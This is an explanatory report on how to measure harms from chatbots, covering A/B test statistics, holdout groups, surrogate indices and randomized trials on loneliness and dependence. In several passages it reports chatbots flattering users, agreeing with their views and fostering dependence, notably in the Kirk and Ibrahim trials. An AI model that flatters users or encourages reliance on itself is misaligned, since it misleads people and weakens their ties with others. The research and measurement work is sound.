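Conversation classifiers avoid the problem of who answers, but a rare harm takes a great many conversations to measure. The study of Claude conversations found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative rise, from 0.076% to 0.0836%. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, the number of conversations needed in each arm is

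n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². This gives about 2.2 million. A service with 100 million conversations a day would collect that many within hours if each arm got 10% of its traffic.

The formula treats every conversation as independent, but one person's conversations tend to resemble one another. Someone who believes that the neighbours are spying on them may discuss it every night. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample by the design effect,

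1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ measures how alike a user's conversations are, from 0 (no more alike than those of strangers) to 1 (all risky or all harmless). With 20 conversations per user and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the company needs about 6.3 million conversations per arm, from some 310,000 users. With a ρ of 0.5, it needs about 23 million from 1.1 million users. The numbers are higher still if some people chat far more than others. Alternatively, the company can sample one conversation from each of 2.2 million users, which makes the correction unnecessary and prevents heavy users from dominating the result.

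Classifier errors increase the required sample size further. With the 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity of the earlier example, the company needs about 19 million conversations per arm, even if they are all independent. If the new version's style also raised the false-alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points, the false increase would be about 13 times as large as the real one. People should therefore read a sample of flagged conversations from each arm without knowing which version produced the replies.

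### Why a week is often too short

In the first days of a test, users may like a new version because it is new, but this novelty effect fades. They may also take time to discover what the new version does well, or to stop avoiding questions that the old one answered badly. Some companies discard the first days of data to remove the novelty effect, but by the end of that period users in the two arms may be having different conversations.

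*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) uses an invented example to show how a test result can reverse when users adapt their requests to the model. Two models both succeed at 90% of routine writing tasks, but the new one succeeds at 70% of difficult tasks and the old one at only 30%. The new model's first replies are so good that most users then give it something harder. Over two rounds, its overall success rate is 81%, compared with about 87% for the old model. An A/B test would therefore favour the old model, even though the new one would do better on a fixed set of prompts.

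The same can happen with harm. Suppose 10% of conversations with the old version are about personal problems and 2% of those go badly, while 0.1% of all other conversations do. The overall rate is 0.29%. A warmer version handles personal problems slightly better, so 1.8% of those conversations go badly. But people confide in it more, and the share of personal conversations rises to 15%. The overall rate rises to about 0.36%. If the company had tested the new version by replaying old conversations, it would have predicted a fall to 0.27%.

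The replay tests whether the new version gives better replies to the same messages, whereas the A/B test also includes the effect of encouraging people to confide in it. For a launch decision, the company needs the A/B result, because people will confide in the new version after the launch too. It should also report the results by topic, or it may blame the new version's replies for a rise caused by a change in what people talk about.

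A product can also keep changing people's behaviour after an intervention ends. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a one-week experiment from 2022 on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. The platform wanted people to go to bed earlier, so it recorded short videos in which celebrities told viewers it was late. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, it raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until each user had received one.

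The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 controls and found that late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign. Only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the controls. Among people who received a reminder because of the experiment, late-night use nearly doubled. Eight weeks after the campaign, the treatment group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher than the control group's.

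Luo and colleagues think that the reminders gave the recommendation algorithm new information about what these users liked, and that it responded by showing them more entertainment. The changes in people's feeds support this explanation. For example, the share of gaming videos was still about 4% higher, in relative terms, over the eight weeks after the campaign. A one-week test would have detected the initial rise but would not have shown that a single video could affect behaviour for two months. The platform might have stopped the campaign and assumed the problem was over.

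The experiment measured how much people used a video feed, not how much sleep they lost. Chatbots differ from video feeds, but those that remember their users, or whose makers retrain them on users' ratings, also adapt to how people respond.

### Holdout groups

To measure long-run effects, a company can keep a holdout group, a random set of users who stay on an old version for months while everyone else gets the updates. This is especially useful when harm accumulates over several updates. Suppose each of twelve monthly updates raises dependence by 0.01 SD. A test of any one update with 40,000 answers per arm would probably miss the effect. But after a year, the holdout group would differ from other users by 0.12 SD, which a survey of about 1,100 people per group could detect.

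Holdouts are hard to maintain. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) notes that business platforms often can't keep a control group on an old model because of maintenance costs and the different experiences users would have of the same product. People in the holdout may also hear about the new version and switch to a competitor. The company can reduce these problems by keeping the group small, holding back only changes to personality and memory, and giving everyone urgent safety fixes. It also has to keep surveying people who leave.

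Users who choose an old model cannot serve as a holdout group. Shortly before OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the company, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day. Many of them were strongly attached to it. If they were lonelier than people who had switched to newer models, their loneliness could be the reason they stayed with GPT-4o rather than an effect of using it.

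### Predicting the long run from the first week

A company that doesn't want to wait months to measure an outcome such as loneliness can use a surrogate index. Analysts start with old data that include both people's behaviour in the first week and the outcome months later. They fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the behaviour. In a new test, they apply the formula to each user's first week and compare the average predictions in the two arms.

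*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) explains that this relies on two assumptions, which often fail. The first, surrogacy, is that once analysts know a user's first-week behaviour, knowing which version the user had does not help them predict the later outcome. A persona that people become attached to only in the second month would violate this, because its effect would not show in the first week. The second, comparability, is that early behaviour has the same relation to the later outcome in the old data as in the new test. A formula fitted before a chatbot had memory may not work for a version with memory.

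Surrogacy also fails if an unmeasured factor affects both the early behaviour and the later outcome (*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, 2024). *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) gives the example of a streaming service. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscription, so the index overstates the effect of extra viewing on retention.

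In the worst case, the prediction has the wrong sign. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Suppose a new chatbot answers questions faster, and 95% of users spend two minutes less on it each day with no effect on their loneliness. The other 5% find it so sympathetic that they spend 20 minutes more each day and become 0.5 SD lonelier. Average use falls by 0.9 minutes a day, while average loneliness rises by 0.025 SD. If heavier users were lonelier in the old data, an index based on minutes of use would predict that the new version makes people less lonely.

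*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared a surrogate index's predictions with two-month results at Netflix. The two agreed on statistical significance about 95% of the time, but always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 79% of the time, because that share of the two-month results was not significant. Of the changes that the index would have led Netflix to launch, 79% also had a significant benefit after two months, but the index missed 35% of the changes that had one. If an index for loneliness missed harmful updates as often, about a third of them would pass the test. Companies would also need long-term data on loneliness to build such an index, so they would still have to run some long studies.

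### When the two arms affect each other

An A/B test assumes that the version one user gets does not affect anyone in the other arm. Economists call violations of this assumption interference or spillover. If a chatbot changes people's social lives, some spillover is almost inevitable, because their friends use chatbots too.

Suppose a new version leads each user to make one fewer phone call to friends each month. In a test with 10% of users, a treated person makes one fewer call and receives 0.1 fewer, since a tenth of their friends are also treated. People in the control arm make as many calls as before but also receive 0.1 fewer, so the arms differ by one call. After the launch, everyone makes one fewer call and receives one fewer, so the true loss is two calls per person. The test measures only half of that loss, and a larger sample of users would not correct the error.

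To include these spillovers, the company can assign each town or school to a single version, so that most friends get the same one. This requires far more people, because people in the same town or school tend to have similar outcomes, just as repeated conversations by one user do. Another design gives the new version to 10% of users in some randomly chosen towns and 90% in others. If people who keep the old version become lonelier in the 90% towns than in the 10% towns, the new version is affecting people who don't use it.

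The arms can also affect each other through model training. If the company trains a shared model on conversations from both arms, the new version influences the control arm and the difference between the arms shrinks. During the test, the company should either train on data from neither arm or keep a separate model for each.

Memory causes a similar problem over time. Suppose a flattering version saves a note that a user is a brilliant inventor, and the company then moves that user back to the old version. The old version reads the note and may go on encouraging the invention, so a test that switches the same people back and forth could underestimate the difference between the versions. Even in an ordinary test, the new version starts with notes the old one wrote, so its first weeks may not show how it treats people who have never used another version. The company can analyse new accounts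 separately, store each version's notes separately, and avoid reusing people who were recently in a test of personality or memory.

### Showing that a version does no meaningful harm

No test can prove that a new version has exactly zero effect. As in the earlier plan for a warmer persona, the company can instead require the whole 95% confidence interval for the harm to lie below a limit set in advance, called a non-inferiority margin.

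Suppose the margin is a rise in dependence of 0.03 SD and the company has 40,000 unbiased answers per arm. The confidence interval for the difference between arms extends about 0.014 SD on each side of the estimate. If the estimate is 0.01 SD, the interval ends at 0.024 and the version passes. If the estimate is 0.02 SD, it ends at 0.034 and the version fails. At 0.015 SD, the interval runs from 0.001 to 0.029, so the version passes even though the increase in dependence is statistically significant. The company should report both facts, because a "non-inferior" version can still harm users.

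Choosing the margin is a moral judgement as well as a statistical one. If dependence is normally distributed and becomes a problem above 2 SD, a rise of 0.03 SD would push about 170,000 more people per 100 million users above that threshold. The persona plan's margin of 0.1 SD would allow about 600,000. That margin suited a trial with 2,000 people per group, but a company with millions of users can set a stricter one. If the company approves many updates in a row, it also needs to limit their combined effect, measured against a holdout group, because an update that adds 0.01 SD would usually pass, but ten of them would add 0.1 SD.

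Careless measurement makes a version more likely to pass because noise hides the harm. In an ordinary test for a benefit, noise tends to hide the benefit, which makes the new product less likely to pass. If a one-question survey has a reliability of 0.5, a true rise of 0.04 SD will look like 0.028 SD, which is below the margin. Including people who hardly ever open the chatbot also dilutes the measured harm. The company should therefore account for the scale's reliability when setting the margin and base the main analysis on people who were regular users before the test.

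A company also needs to decide in advance when to stop the test. If analysts check the results five times, at equal intervals, and stop as soon as a difference is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. The statistician Stuart Pocock proposed a stricter limit for repeated checks. With five checks, a difference counts only if it is at least 2.41 times its standard error, instead of the usual 1.96. The company could pause the test if evidence of harm passed this limit at any check, but declare the version acceptable only at the planned end. Otherwise it might stop because of a favorable chance result, before slower harms had appeared. A few very serious incidents should also be enough to pause the test while staff investigate, even if the averages show no harm.

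Finally, the new version should have to pass separately for vulnerable users, because a large benefit to others can hide harm to them. The company has to identify these users from surveys or records that predate the test. If it classified them by what they said during the test, a warmer version that encouraged people to talk about their depression would appear to have more vulnerable users. Many of them would be only mildly depressed, so the group's average condition might look better than that of vulnerable users in the control arm.

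Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking, so vulnerable groups may not be tiny. If the figure is 5%, a survey with 40,000 answers per arm would include about 2,000 of these people in each arm, enough to detect a difference of 0.09 SD. Ruling out a difference of 0.03 SD would take about 18,000 of them per arm. The company can invite a larger share of these users to the survey, then give each of their answers less weight when it calculates the average for everyone.

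## Randomized trials that assign people a chatbot for weeks

An A/B test compares versions of a product among people who already use it. Researchers who recruit volunteers can pay them to talk to one chatbot or another every day, or to do crosswords instead, and can question them at length before and after. But these trials are much smaller than A/B tests, and each can measure only the effect of what the researchers randomly assigned. If researchers give everyone a chatbot and randomize only whether it has a voice, they can measure the effect of the voice but not whether chatbots make people lonely.

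### A trial in which everyone had a chatbot

The best-known trial, by Fang and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, accompanied the log study by Phang and colleagues. In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

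On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month than at the start. But nobody went without a chatbot, so we can't tell how their loneliness would have changed without one. People may be more likely to volunteer for such a study when they are lonelier than usual, and their loneliness would then tend to fall even without a chatbot.

In a May 2025 *Frontiers in Medicine* commentary, *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues nevertheless argue that the main takeaway should be this fall in loneliness, especially with the engaging voice. The fall is a before-and-after comparison, so randomization doesn't rule out other causes. The engaging voice's advantage came from comparing randomized groups, but that result had a different problem.

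### How holding use constant can create an effect

In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that voice was initially associated with less loneliness and dependence than text, although the advantage shrank among heavy users. These comparisons controlled for daily use. The main regressions in the second version, from October 2025, do not control for daily use, and the researchers report no significant effects of the conditions overall. Personal conversations were still associated with lower emotional dependence, but the researchers made so many comparisons that this result could easily be due to chance.

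Comparing people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time can undo the randomization. Suppose giving a chatbot a voice has no effect on loneliness. In each group, half the people are lonely and score 60 on a loneliness scale throughout, while the other half are content and score 40. Lonely people chat more than content people. Voice makes chatting more fun, so everyone who gets it chats five minutes longer.

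| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Content people (score 40) | 5 minutes a day | 10 minutes a day |
| Lonely people (score 60) | 10 minutes a day | 15 minutes a day |
| Average loneliness score | 50 | 50 |

The text and voice groups are equally lonely overall, as they should be. But if an analyst looks only at people who chat for 10 minutes a day, all the text users are lonely and all the voice users are content, so voice seems to reduce loneliness by 20 points. A regression that holds minutes constant gives the same wrong answer.

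Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start. How many minutes people then spend with the chatbot depends on both what they are like and which chatbot they got, so people matched on minutes across the groups tend to differ in how lonely they were to begin with. Researchers can safely adjust for anything they measured before the assignment, such as age or earlier loneliness. Adjusting for something that came afterwards, such as use, trust or enjoyment, can create a false effect or hide a real one.

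The example doesn't prove that voice's advantage in the first version arose this way. But the unadjusted comparison is more reliable. It is also more practical because it measures the full effect of giving people a voice chatbot, including the effect of any extra time they spend talking to it.

### Heavier use is not a randomized dose

In both versions, people who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, socialized less and had more problematic use. This looks like a dose-response relationship, which would be strong evidence of harm if researchers had randomly assigned how long people chatted. But participants chose how long to chat, so the result is a correlation, with the same rival explanations as any survey of heavy users.

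Ophir and colleagues think it is more likely that distressed people turned to the chatbot more often. They point out that participants used it for only 5.3 minutes a day on average, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, which seems very little time to make anyone lonelier.

One of their statistical arguments is mistaken, though. They object that Fang and colleagues predicted people's final loneliness, adjusting for loneliness at the start, when they should have predicted the change. In their example, a heavy user called Jonny goes from a loneliness score of 32, the highest possible, to 22. They argue that the analysis would link his heavy use with loneliness because he is still lonelier than most people.

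In fact, the analysis compares Jonny with what his first score predicts. In the regression they criticize, the coefficient for baseline loneliness was 0.877. If the average score is 18 at both surveys, someone who starts at 32 should end at about

18 + 0.877 × (32 − 18) ≈ 30

Jonny ends 8 points below that, so he would count as evidence that heavy use goes with less loneliness. Predicting the change in loneliness, with the same adjustment for baseline, would give the same coefficient for use.

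Reverse causation is still a serious possibility because, as in the panels, adjusting for one noisy questionnaire removes only part of the real differences between people. A break-up during the month could also produce the correlation.

Ophir and colleagues also consider the effects too small to mean much in practice, though they warn that a lack of clear evidence for harm is not evidence of safety. The strongest interaction in one of the analyses they discuss is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.05, which would be trivial for a therapist treating one patient. But between two groups of equal size, that correlation is a difference of about 0.1 SD, which is enough to push hundreds of thousands of people over a threshold if 100 million use the product.

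One recommendation is that future trials randomize how long people use a chatbot. For example, researchers could ask one group to chat for 5 minutes a day and another for 30. They would have to compare the groups as assigned, even if many people in the second group chatted for only 12 minutes a day.

### Five doses of warmth

Kirk and colleagues, at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, randomized the chatbot's warmth rather than the time people spent with it. They made five versions of the same chatbot that differed in how hard they tried to form a relationship with the user. To make them, the researchers used a steering vector, which changes the model internally, instead of written instructions, which a user can often override by asking a formal chatbot to talk like a close friend.

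A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers generated thousands of examples that paired a warm, personal reply with a formal, distant one, and used them to train another list, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's own numbers makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely. The researchers used five steering strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1). When simulated users asked for a different manner, the steered model's warmth changed by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while the warmth of models that relied on written instructions changed by about four points.

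The dial raised the model's sycophancy along with its warmth. Its score on standard sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a range slightly wider than the trial's. The trial therefore can't separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

The 2,028 UK adults in the main trial talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who had at least one conversation stayed to the end, and drop-out did not differ between the groups. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session with the chatbot and answered another survey about a month later.

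### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues tested whether warm chatbots separate wanting from liking in the same way.

People rated the warm versions as more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap shrank from 11 points out of 100 to 4. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points.

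People did not come to want the chatbot less. Separation distress was on average 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose faster over the month. People who had used the warm versions also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in the future. Yet their sense that the chatbot understood them declined.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. A trial of only the warmest and coldest versions would have missed this peak. The researchers also scored 100 leading models on the same scale. The median 2025 release scored 0.28, so an ordinary assistant was already fairly close to the setting with the largest effects.

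Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers also let them choose at the end between leaving at once and spending extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. 44% said goodbye. This rate did not differ significantly on average between warm and cold versions, partly because people also said goodbye surprisingly often to the coldest one.

The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which suggests that attachment grows with exposure. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-session trial. Although both groups came from the same pool, people willing to commit to a month of daily conversations may differ from those who take part in one session.

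### One extra person in 23

Kirk and colleagues also classified people by whether their own liking and wanting went up or down over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They regard the 23% who liked the chatbot less while wanting it more as showing signs of dependency. Their estimate is that for every 23 people who get a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person will show this pattern. Epidemiologists call this figure the number needed to harm:

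number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with the exposure − risk without it)

A smaller number means the exposure is more dangerous. A value of 23 corresponds to a difference of 4.3 percentage points, such as a rise from about 21% to 25%. When the researchers combined warmth with emotional topics, the number fell to 11.

The estimate of 23 is quite uncertain. It comes from a one-sided test, which checks only whether the warm versions increase the risk. The p-value was 0.025, whereas an ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from almost no extra risk to about 9 percentage points, or one extra person in every 11 or 12. The one-sided test is defensible because the predicted effect was an increase, but its p-value is not directly comparable with those from two-sided tests.

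It is also debatable whether the pattern is a harm. Wanting rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 41%. If the two changes were unrelated, about 28% of people would show both by chance, but only 23% did. "Wanting" here means separation distress, which rose mainly in the final week.

### Did warmth affect people's health?

The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social ties into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The difference between people assigned warm and cold versions of the chatbot was 0.00 SD for emotional health (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

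These intervals suggest that four weeks with a warm chatbot worsened emotional health by at most about 0.05 SD, if at all, compared with four weeks with a cold one. That would fall within the 0.1 SD margin in the plan for a warmer persona, but not the stricter 0.03 SD margin for a company with millions of users.

The topic of conversation had a clearer effect. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 SD (interval 0.01 to 0.11). This may be because personal conversations did harm or because policy conversations did good. Kirk and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because people who discussed personal matters were no worse off than those who had only a single session. However, this again compares the two trials, and people were not randomly assigned between them.

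### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) separated flattery from friendliness by giving all their chatbots the same instructions on tone and style and varying only how they treated the user's views. The sycophantic chatbot supported those views, the neutral one offered several perspectives, and the third challenged the user. The researchers used a second step to remove any leftover praise from the neutral chatbot's replies.

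In the longest of the five studies, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to one of these chatbots or to none. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations in which the user was considering or had done something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Flattery is most likely to matter in such cases, so the effects may be smaller when people mostly make routine requests, such as asking for recipes.

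People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one (a difference of 0.20 SD), though the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The sycophantic-chatbot group also had a weaker preference for asking friends and family for advice over asking the AI, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

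The shift in where people would go for advice was one of four primary outcomes. The other three (feeling understood by others, intellectual humility and an inflated self-view) showed no significant effect. The fall in social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, though preregistered. With about 340 people in each group, a difference of 0.20 SD is near the smallest the study could reliably detect, so the true effect is probably somewhat smaller.

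Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling effortlessly understood by a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Statistically, this narrower gap accounts for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. But the gap arose after people were assigned a chatbot, so this calculation could go wrong in the same way as one that holds minutes of use constant.

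A shorter experiment on 592 people supports the explanation more directly. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected it to take more effort to make a partner, friend or relative understand the problem (0.18 SD), and they felt less need to discuss it further (0.26 SD). The researchers also considered whether the chatbot had turned users against their friends by taking the users' side in quarrels. A test on 1,099 people found no increase in blame after one conversation, though twelve might have a different effect.

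The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties or agreeable personalities. This fits a small shift in many users better than a large shift in a few vulnerable users, although a study of this size could easily miss differences between subgroups. Users would not necessarily avoid a sycophantic chatbot. In another of the studies, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

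Drop-out is unlikely to explain the difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups, which had the same workload. It is a bigger concern for comparisons with people who had no chatbot. Only 84% of people in the chatbot groups completed all 12 sessions, while 90% of those without one completed their only task, two surveys.

### Word games, strangers and ordinary life

A trial needs a control group that doesn't use a chatbot to show whether chatbots are harmful at all, and not just which version is worse. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. They checked daily screenshots and paid bonuses for regular use, and participants did their task on 6.6 days a week on average.

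Among the 155 people who finished, loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or larger. The result is evidence against a dramatic effect within three weeks, but the trial could not have detected a diffuse one. The chatbot group expressed a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

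Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships, usually a positive one. They think this perception is a key mechanism by which chatbots affect social life. But they did not randomize how humanlike Replika seemed, and some people may give high ratings to everything. In the control group, people who attributed more of a mind to the word games also reported that the games affected their relationships more, with a correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.52 for the chatbot. Seeing Replika as humanlike made no detectable difference on the separate social health scale, which did not ask about the chatbot.

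*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, at a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion. The paper cites this as a reason not to call companions inherently addictive. The finding is only mildly reassuring, because few of the people assigned to Replika had sought a companion, and Wordle offers a new puzzle every day.

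UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes another trial, in which researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The chatbot did improve people's mood, according to UBC News' 2026 article of the same title, so researchers who measured only mood might have judged it a success.

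*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports on by far the largest trial. A random half of a sample of French adults were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Those who had the conversations became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the control group, and they ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the study included 12,365 people and that those in the AI group also spent less time in person with friends and family.

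This is the best evidence so far that personal conversations with AI can cause loneliness. The effect on each person may still be small, because a study this large can detect very slight differences. When the researchers registered the trial as *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), they planned for 10,000 participants and calculated that they could detect an effect of 0.06 SD even if a fifth dropped out.

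Participants knew what the researchers had asked them to do, and some may have reported more loneliness because they expected AI conversations to cause it. That expectation less easily explains the extra dinners alone, although participants reported those themselves too. The researchers never saw the conversations and relied on participants to count the days they had them.

It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the AI. The control group had no daily task, and dwelling on personal problems every day might lower people's mood even if they did it in a diary. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that AI conversations may prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out or call someone. Kirk and colleagues found slightly worse emotional health after personal conversations, which is consistent with this. The student trial did include a journal, but one sentence a day is too little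 writing to test whether a diary would have the same effect.

### Why the trials seem to disagree

Some of these trials found harm and others did not, but they made different comparisons and could detect effects of very different sizes. The last column of the table below gives roughly the smallest effect each trial could detect with 80% power. The figure for Kirk and colleagues applies to the health scores and is derived from their confidence intervals. Fréget and colleagues' figure is the one they planned for, and the rest come from the standard formula.

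| Trial | People and length | Main comparison | Result | Smallest difference it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981, 28 days | Voice against text, and personal against other conversations | No significant effects overall | 0.22 SD |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | Warm versions against cold ones | More separation distress, no detectable change in health | 0.07 SD |
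| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364, three weeks | Sycophantic chatbot against a neutral one | Less satisfaction with social interactions, no less time with others | 0.22 SD |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183, 21 days | Replika against word games | No significant effect on loneliness or social health | 0.45 SD |
| Student trial described by UBC Psychology | 296, two weeks | Chatbot against a human stranger or a journal | Only texting a person reduced loneliness | 0.4 SD |
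| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365, 28 days | Daily personal AI conversations against usual life | More loneliness and depressed mood, more dinners alone | 0.06 SD |

Suppose that a cold chatbot makes people 0.08 SD lonelier than they would be if they carried on as usual, and a warm one makes them 0.10 SD lonelier. A trial like the French one would probably detect the harm from either chatbot. A trial that compared the two chatbots with each other would almost certainly show no detectable difference, because the true difference is only 0.02 SD. Both results would be correct, but a reader who saw only the second might conclude that warm chatbots are harmless.

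The amount of use also differed. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged about 5 minutes a day, and Kirk and colleagues asked for 5 to 10 minutes on weekdays. In the French trial, people could choose their own AI tool and talk as long as they liked. The control group could also keep using AI, so the trial measured the effect of extra personal conversations rather than of having access to a chatbot. None of these trials randomly assigned people to use a companion chatbot for two hours a day, as some users do.

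Effects may also depend on who takes part. A chatbot can reduce how often people have dinner with friends only if they have a social life to begin with. It could therefore help some people and harm others, so the French result need not contradict the study described in PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*.

All the trials in the table lasted two to four weeks. The shrinking lead of the warm versions shows that this is long enough for novelty to start wearing off, but a friendship may take months to lapse. Researchers had also asked or paid most participants to use a chatbot, so few were people who had sought one out and grown attached to it. Researchers can study such people by asking a random subset of existing users to stop, as Zhao and colleagues did.

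## Randomized trials that take the chatbot away

A trial that gives people a chatbot works best with volunteers who have never used one, and such people are becoming harder to find. According to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in February 2026. In Pew's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026), 61% of people under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 or over. Young people who still avoid it may have particular reasons, so results from them might not apply to anyone else.

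New users also haven't had time to form habits. Someone who has taken every small question to ChatGPT for two years may have stopped asking a colleague or a sister, and a four-week trial with beginners would not detect that change. A deactivation study randomly assigns existing users to stop using a product for a time. Dora Zhao led the main study of this kind on AI. In an interview for *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), she said her team chose this design because AI assistants were already common when they planned the work and they wanted to know the effects of sustained use.

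### Giving up Facebook

Economists had already tried this design on social media. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections and asked how much they would want to be paid to give it up for four weeks. The researchers took the 61% who asked for less than $102 and paid a random subset of them to stop. This freed about an hour a day, which people spent partly watching television alone and partly with friends and family. Their well-being improved by 0.09 SD. Several weeks after the trial, they reported using the Facebook app 22% less than the control group. They may have broken a habit, or found that they liked life without Facebook more than they had expected. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) estimates that addiction causes about a third of social media use.

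A much larger study followed before the 2020 presidential election. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) worked with Meta to recruit 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest, the comparison group, $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because both groups were asked to take a break, everyone knew the study was about quitting, which makes demand effects and differential drop-out less likely. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD among people who quit Facebook and 0.041 SD among those who quit Instagram. Only the Facebook result stayed significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

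Some participants also let the researchers track their phone use. Those who deactivated Facebook put about three quarters of the time they saved into other apps, and those who deactivated Instagram put all of it into other apps. A deactivation study therefore compares a product with whatever people use instead. If researchers blocked only ChatGPT, many people would switch to Claude or Gemini.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

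Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 of them to give up all AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day. Participants installed a Chrome extension, which blocked 36 AI websites and checked their ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including those sent from a phone. People in the two-week group earned $80 if they complied, and those in the one-day group earned $5.71. Everyone could earn another $22.25 for completing surveys.

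About four in five participants had used AI for social purposes, but some 84% said they used it most often for productivity. Only 3.2% of participants' past conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks off rather than one day | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD | 0.03 |
| Social support | +0.10 SD | 0.02 |
| In-person interactions, from the main surveys | +0.18 SD | 0.02 |
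| Social interactions, from daily surveys | +0.15 SD | 0.007 |
| Time spent socializing, from daily surveys | +0.13 SD | 0.08 |
| Time spent working, from daily surveys | −0.05 SD | 0.58 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 SD | 0.02 |

The average difference in time spent socializing was not significant, but the gap between the groups widened significantly over the two weeks (p < 0.001). The researchers detected no effect on mood or general well-being.

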